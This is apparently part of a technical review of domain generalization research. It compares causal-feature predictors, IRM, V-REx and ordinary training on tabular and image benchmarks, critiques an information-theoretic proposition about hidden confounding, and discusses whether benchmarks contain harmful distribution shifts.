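Large pretrained models make the scores harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) shows that a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, can already contain information about the test environment, especially if the test images resemble ImageNet. Training from scratch would avoid this leak, but data sets such as PACS are too small for that. Models pretrained on captioned images have the same problem. When researchers split DomainBed's test images by how well such a model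 already matched each image to the text of its label, recent methods performed very well on the well-matched images, but every method performed poorly on the others. A high score may therefore depend more on what the pretraining data covered than on the method.

### Causal features on sixteen tabular tasks

A simpler way to use causal knowledge is to train an ordinary model only on features that cause the label. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data are tabular and come from naturally different environments.

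Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They call a feature causal if it almost certainly influences the label and it is hard to argue that the label influences it. The arguably causal group adds features whose influence is only plausible and features that the label may also influence. Anti-causal features are effects of the label. In the diabetes task, education and former smoking are causal. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change a person's weight and eating habits. High blood pressure and heart disease are anti-causal.

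For each group of features, Nastl and Hardt trained neural networks, boosted trees and other models. Boosted trees add up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They tuned each method over 50 trials and selected models by their accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.

In all 16 tasks, models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training environments, up to the margin of error. The arguably causal features did at least as well as the smaller causal group in every task. In a new environment, accuracy fell significantly less with all features in seven tasks. It fell less with causal features only in predicting hospital deaths, where the model predicted the most common label.

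Five tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better than a constant in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new ones. But adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks.

Eight tasks had enough training environments to test IRM, V-REx and three other causal methods. None of these methods improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms for discovering causes from data did not help, because they usually returned no causes. One of them, the PC algorithm, listed the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

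Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in how they sorted the features could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal group, and drew 500 random subsets of features for each task. Exceptions appeared only in ASSISTments, where the label is whether a student answers a question correctly. In that task, accuracy in new environments rose when the model's inputs left out the skill the question tested. That skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so this result isn't evidence in favour of causal features.

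These results are strong evidence against using only the features that are almost certainly causal, but weaker evidence about using a complete set of causes, because the sets of features classed as causal were often very small. In the hospital-death task, Nastl and Hardt classed five of 7,491 features as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, models limited to causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

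Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that the findings are also compatible with the theory. The worst-case guarantee for causal predictors requires that all direct causes be among the features and allows arbitrarily large interventions on them. In their simulations, as in the linear example with two environments, causal features did best only after a strong shift.

They suggest that ordinary training might do well because, if the environments are reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in all. This is correct when the weights depend only on the inputs, which is covariate shift, but it fails if they also depend on the label. For example, the shop with reversed seasons has the same four combinations of purchases as the original, in different proportions, but its best classifier makes the opposite predictions.

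### Hidden confounding as an explanation

Reddy and colleagues attribute both the success of ordinary training and the usefulness of non-causal features to hidden confounding. When the context changes, there may be no useful invariant relation to learn, and non-causal features can help because they carry information about the context.

Their experiments used eight tabular data sets, also used by Nastl and Hardt, although the text suggests that the averages include only the six with several training environments. The first three columns of the table give average accuracy in new environments over five random choices of settings. The last column gives results for five of the data sets after tuning.

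| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features | All features, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 | not reported |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 | 80.9 |
| Group-DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 | 79.6 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 | 65.5 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 | not reported |

Boosted trees lost about seven points when restricted to causal features. Three of the five methods, however, did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with all features.

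Boosted trees and IRM differ in both model type and training objective, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The ordinary neural network is a better baseline for IRM and V-REx, which also trained neural networks. It led IRM by about 8 points and V-REx by about 10. Averaging over random settings penalizes methods that are sensitive to their settings. For example, V-REx's penalty weight could be 0.1, 10 or 100.

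For the tuned results, Reddy and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each method and data set, and chose the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. IRM still trailed the ordinary network by 15 points, but the individual results suggest that its training failed. On each of food stamps, income and unemployment, all five runs of IRM had the same accuracy to two decimal places, as they would if the network always predicted the most common label. On diabetes, IRM averaged 43.5% with a standard deviation of 31.9, as it would if two runs predicted that nobody had diabetes and three predicted that everybody did.

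IRM with a very small penalty is nearly the same as ordinary training, so a wide enough tuning search should have brought it close to the ordinary network. The tuned results therefore show that IRM is hard to train, but don't show how well a properly trained IRM model handles these shifts. The comparison with Group-DRO, which trailed the ordinary network by only 1.3 points, is more informative.

By the same calculation, predicting "no diabetes" for everyone in the new environment would be about 82.6% accurate, compared with 83.2% for the ordinary network. Accuracy hardly distinguishes a useful model from a useless one when one label is this common. Nastl and Hardt's conclusions also held under balanced accuracy, which gives both labels equal weight.

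### Testing the theory

Reddy and colleagues base their explanation on mutual information. I(X;Y) is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X, measured in bits, and I(X;Y|E) is the same reduction when the environment E is already known. Two identities connect these quantities:

I(X;Y) = I(X;Y|E) + I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|X)

I(X;Y) = I(X;Y|E) + I(X;E) − I(X;E|Y)

The paper calls I(Y;E) label shift and I(Y;E|X) concept shift. Concept shift measures how much information the environment adds about the label once the input is known, and is zero if P(Y|X) is the same in every environment.

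Both identities are correct. Proposition 4.2 then states that if a hidden context influences both input and label, the remaining terms cancel. For a prediction Ŷ computed from features φ(X), this gives

I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ(X);Y|E) − I(φ(X);Y|Ŷ)

The last term is the information about the label that is in the features but not in the prediction. If φ(X) = X and this term is zero, the proposition reduces to I(X;Y) = I(X;Y|E). Reddy and colleagues conclude that a model should learn the relation between input and label within each environment.

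The ice-cream shop is a counterexample. If each season is an environment, the values are:

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| I(X;Y) | 0.366 |
| I(X;Y\|E) | 0.019 |
| I(Y;E) | 0.471 |
| I(Y;E\|X) | 0.124 |
| I(X;E) | 0.531 |
| I(X;E\|Y) | 0.184 |

An ice-cream purchase is informative about T-shirts mostly because it indicates the season, and it adds very little once the season is known. The proposition also fails for environments that differ less. If 90% of customers come in summer in one shop and 10% in another, I(X;Y|E) is 0.136 bits, while I(X;Y) for the pooled data is still 0.366 bits.

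The error lies in the two inequalities that the proof uses when the input influences the label:

I(X;E|Y) ≥ I(X;E) and I(Y;E) ≥ I(Y;E|X)

By the two identities above, I(X;E) − I(X;E|Y) equals I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|X). The first inequality requires this difference to be zero or negative, and the second requires it to be zero or positive, so both can hold only if it is zero, which is what the proof is supposed to establish. In the shop example the first inequality is false, because X and E are already strongly associated through the season and knowing Y makes part of that association redundant. The proof justifies the inequality only on the grounds that Y is a collider, so conditioning on it opens a path between X and E. The proof for labels that influence the input has the same fault.

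Some of the reported values are also impossible. A yes-or-no label has at most one bit of uncertainty, so concept shift cannot exceed one bit. For seven of the eight data sets, Reddy and colleagues report values between 1.88 and 2.13. I(X;E) − I(X;E|Y) and I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|X) must be equal, but on the food stamps data set they estimated the first at −0.018 and the second at −2.088. They used a nearest-neighbour method, which can be unreliable for a variable with only two values.

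The paper treats these estimates as a sign of hidden confounding. Even accurate estimates would not establish hidden confounding, because P(Y|X) can change for other reasons. For example, a state that changes its eligibility rules for food stamps directly changes who receives them.

The conference version does not correct the proposition. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues present it as a theorem in *When Shifts Happen*, the slides for their 2026 talk. In the published abstract, Reddy and colleagues still say they prove that generalization requires learning environment-specific relationships. Papernotes' summary of *When Shift Happens* gives lower accuracies for the conference version, 72.9% for boosted trees and 62.8% for IRM, but boosted trees remain ahead.

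### What survives of the explanation

The case for using information about the environment does not depend on the faulty proposition. In the shop, the purchase and the season together provide 0.490 bits about the label, compared with 0.366 for the purchase alone. The difference, 0.124 bits, is the concept shift. A model can use this extra information in a new environment only if something identifies the relation that holds there.

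In Reddy and colleagues' simulation where pooling reversed the slope, IRM, V-REx and Group-DRO also learned a slope with the wrong sign. A linear regression recovered the correct sign when it was given summary statistics of each environment's inputs, such as their mean and quantiles, in addition to the inputs themselves. These statistics served as a rough proxy for the context, and an analyst can compute them for a new environment without labels. They work only if the change in context can be inferred from the distribution of the inputs, which isn't possible when the shop's seasons reverse.

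The argument for using proxies also still holds. If the cashier records who wears sandals, as before, purchase and sandals together provide 0.392 bits of information about T-shirts, and the remaining concept shift falls from 0.124 to 0.097 bits. In simulations by Reddy and colleagues, adding more proxies steadily reduced the prediction error.

The general claim that informative non-causal features reduce concept shift needs further assumptions. The proof relies on the statement that "conditioning usually reduces mutual information", and "usually" is not enough for a theorem. A proxy can increase concept shift if its own relation to the context varies. For example, sandals would indicate summer in most shops but might indicate winter in a shop beside an indoor pool. A model that relied on sandals would then make new errors.

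The same research group has since proposed an explanation for the strength of boosted trees. In *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue that boosting implicitly divides the data into environments that are robust to hidden confounding, and predicts well within each. They report support from simulations and real data. The paper's slides repeat the equation from Proposition 4.2, so any part of the argument that uses it needs another justification. Boosted trees also have more ordinary advantages on tabular data, including automatic feature selection and tolerance of missing values.

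### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

One defense of causal methods is that the usual benchmarks do not test what these methods are for. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, start from accuracy on the line, a pattern on many benchmarks in which models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in new ones. If spurious associations did serious harm in the new environments, models that exploited them would gain accuracy in the training environments and lose it in the new ones.

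According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is useful only if the association between non-causal features and the label reverses in the new environment or becomes weak enough relative to the noise.

Suppose a new shop sells ice cream to 80% of summer customers and 20% of winter customers, a slightly weaker link than in the training shop. The ordinary predictor's excess squared error is then 0.004 and the interventional predictor's is 0.032, so the ordinary predictor is still more accurate, as it is in training. Only a larger shift, such as the reversal of the seasons, changes the ranking. Ordinary training would therefore always score better on a benchmark made up only of shops like this new one, even if reversals were a serious danger in practice.

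Salaudeen and colleagues audited widely used data sets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) says the audit covered image data from DomainBed and WILDS, a collection of natural shifts. It also covered CivilComments, a set of online comments, where the team did find spurious correlations. The team recommends benchmarks without accuracy on the line, and warns against averaging results over data sets and against selecting models under conditions unlike those in which they will be used. They suggest looking for suitable data in natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

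*Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar criticism of particular benchmarks. One WILDS data set uses test satellite images that are several years newer than the training images, but it doesn't deliberately reverse any association from training. Waterbirds has a strong spurious association with the background but no new test environment. Of the benchmarks the paper reviews, the coloured digits have both a spurious association and a new environment.

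Accuracy on the line can also hide failures within a single test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed OODSelect, which searches for test examples on which models with higher training-environment accuracy do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues report that such subsets sometimes contain more than half of the standard test set. A search for a negative relation might also pick out mislabelled examples, so it matters that the subsets are semantically coherent. In a medical example from MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

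This reply weakens the evidence against causal methods but does not show that they work. Tests without harmful shifts cannot show the benefit of robustness to them, but a causal method may still fail when such shifts occur. If most natural shifts leave useful associations intact, ordinary training is also the right default for them. Nastl and Hardt say the burden of proof is on proponents of causal methods to provide real data sets where the methods succeed. They name two promising cases, pneumonia deaths outside hospitals and hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system.

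### Injected shifts and inferred contexts

To guarantee a harmful shift, *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial associations to clinical data and reversed them in the test environment. Some methods beat ordinary training, but the gain was significant only when the association was so extreme that ordinary training relied on it completely and did worse than chance after the reversal. Even then, the other methods were far less accurate than ordinary training on data without the artificial association.

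The choice of training environments can strongly affect the results of such tests. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) used similar coloured digits, and existing methods did poorly in the environment that reversed the association between colour and label. Adding a training environment in which colour agreed with the label 70% of the time did not solve the problem, but adding one with a reversed association brought the worst accuracy much closer to the median. In practice, an analyst can't count on having a training environment that already contains the reversal a model will later face.

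The next table groups the main comparisons by kind of shift and by how the researchers chose the settings. The researchers supplied environment labels in all of these tests.

| Comparison | Shift | Settings | Result relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | mostly natural | three selection rules | no clear gain |
| Nastl and Hardt | natural | tuned on training environments | no gain from causal methods on eight tasks |
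| Reddy and colleagues, all methods | natural | random | IRM 8 points lower, V-REx 10 points lower |
| Reddy and colleagues, tuned | natural | tuned on training environments | Group-DRO 1 point lower, IRM 15 points lower |
| Coloured digits, from the V-REx paper | injected | tuned on the test environment | IRM 50 points higher, V-REx 52 points higher |

The largest gains come from the test that had both an injected reversal and settings tuned on the test environment. They show how much a penalty can help when researchers already know which shift to expect.

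None of the natural-shift comparisons in the table includes CaseQ, CaNet or Causal Fine-Tuning, so they provide little evidence about methods that infer an unrecorded context. Gao and colleagues did test CaNet, but on graphs they constructed themselves. An independent test on natural shifts would need to compare CaNet with an ordinary ensemble of the same size and choose the settings for both without labels from the test environment.
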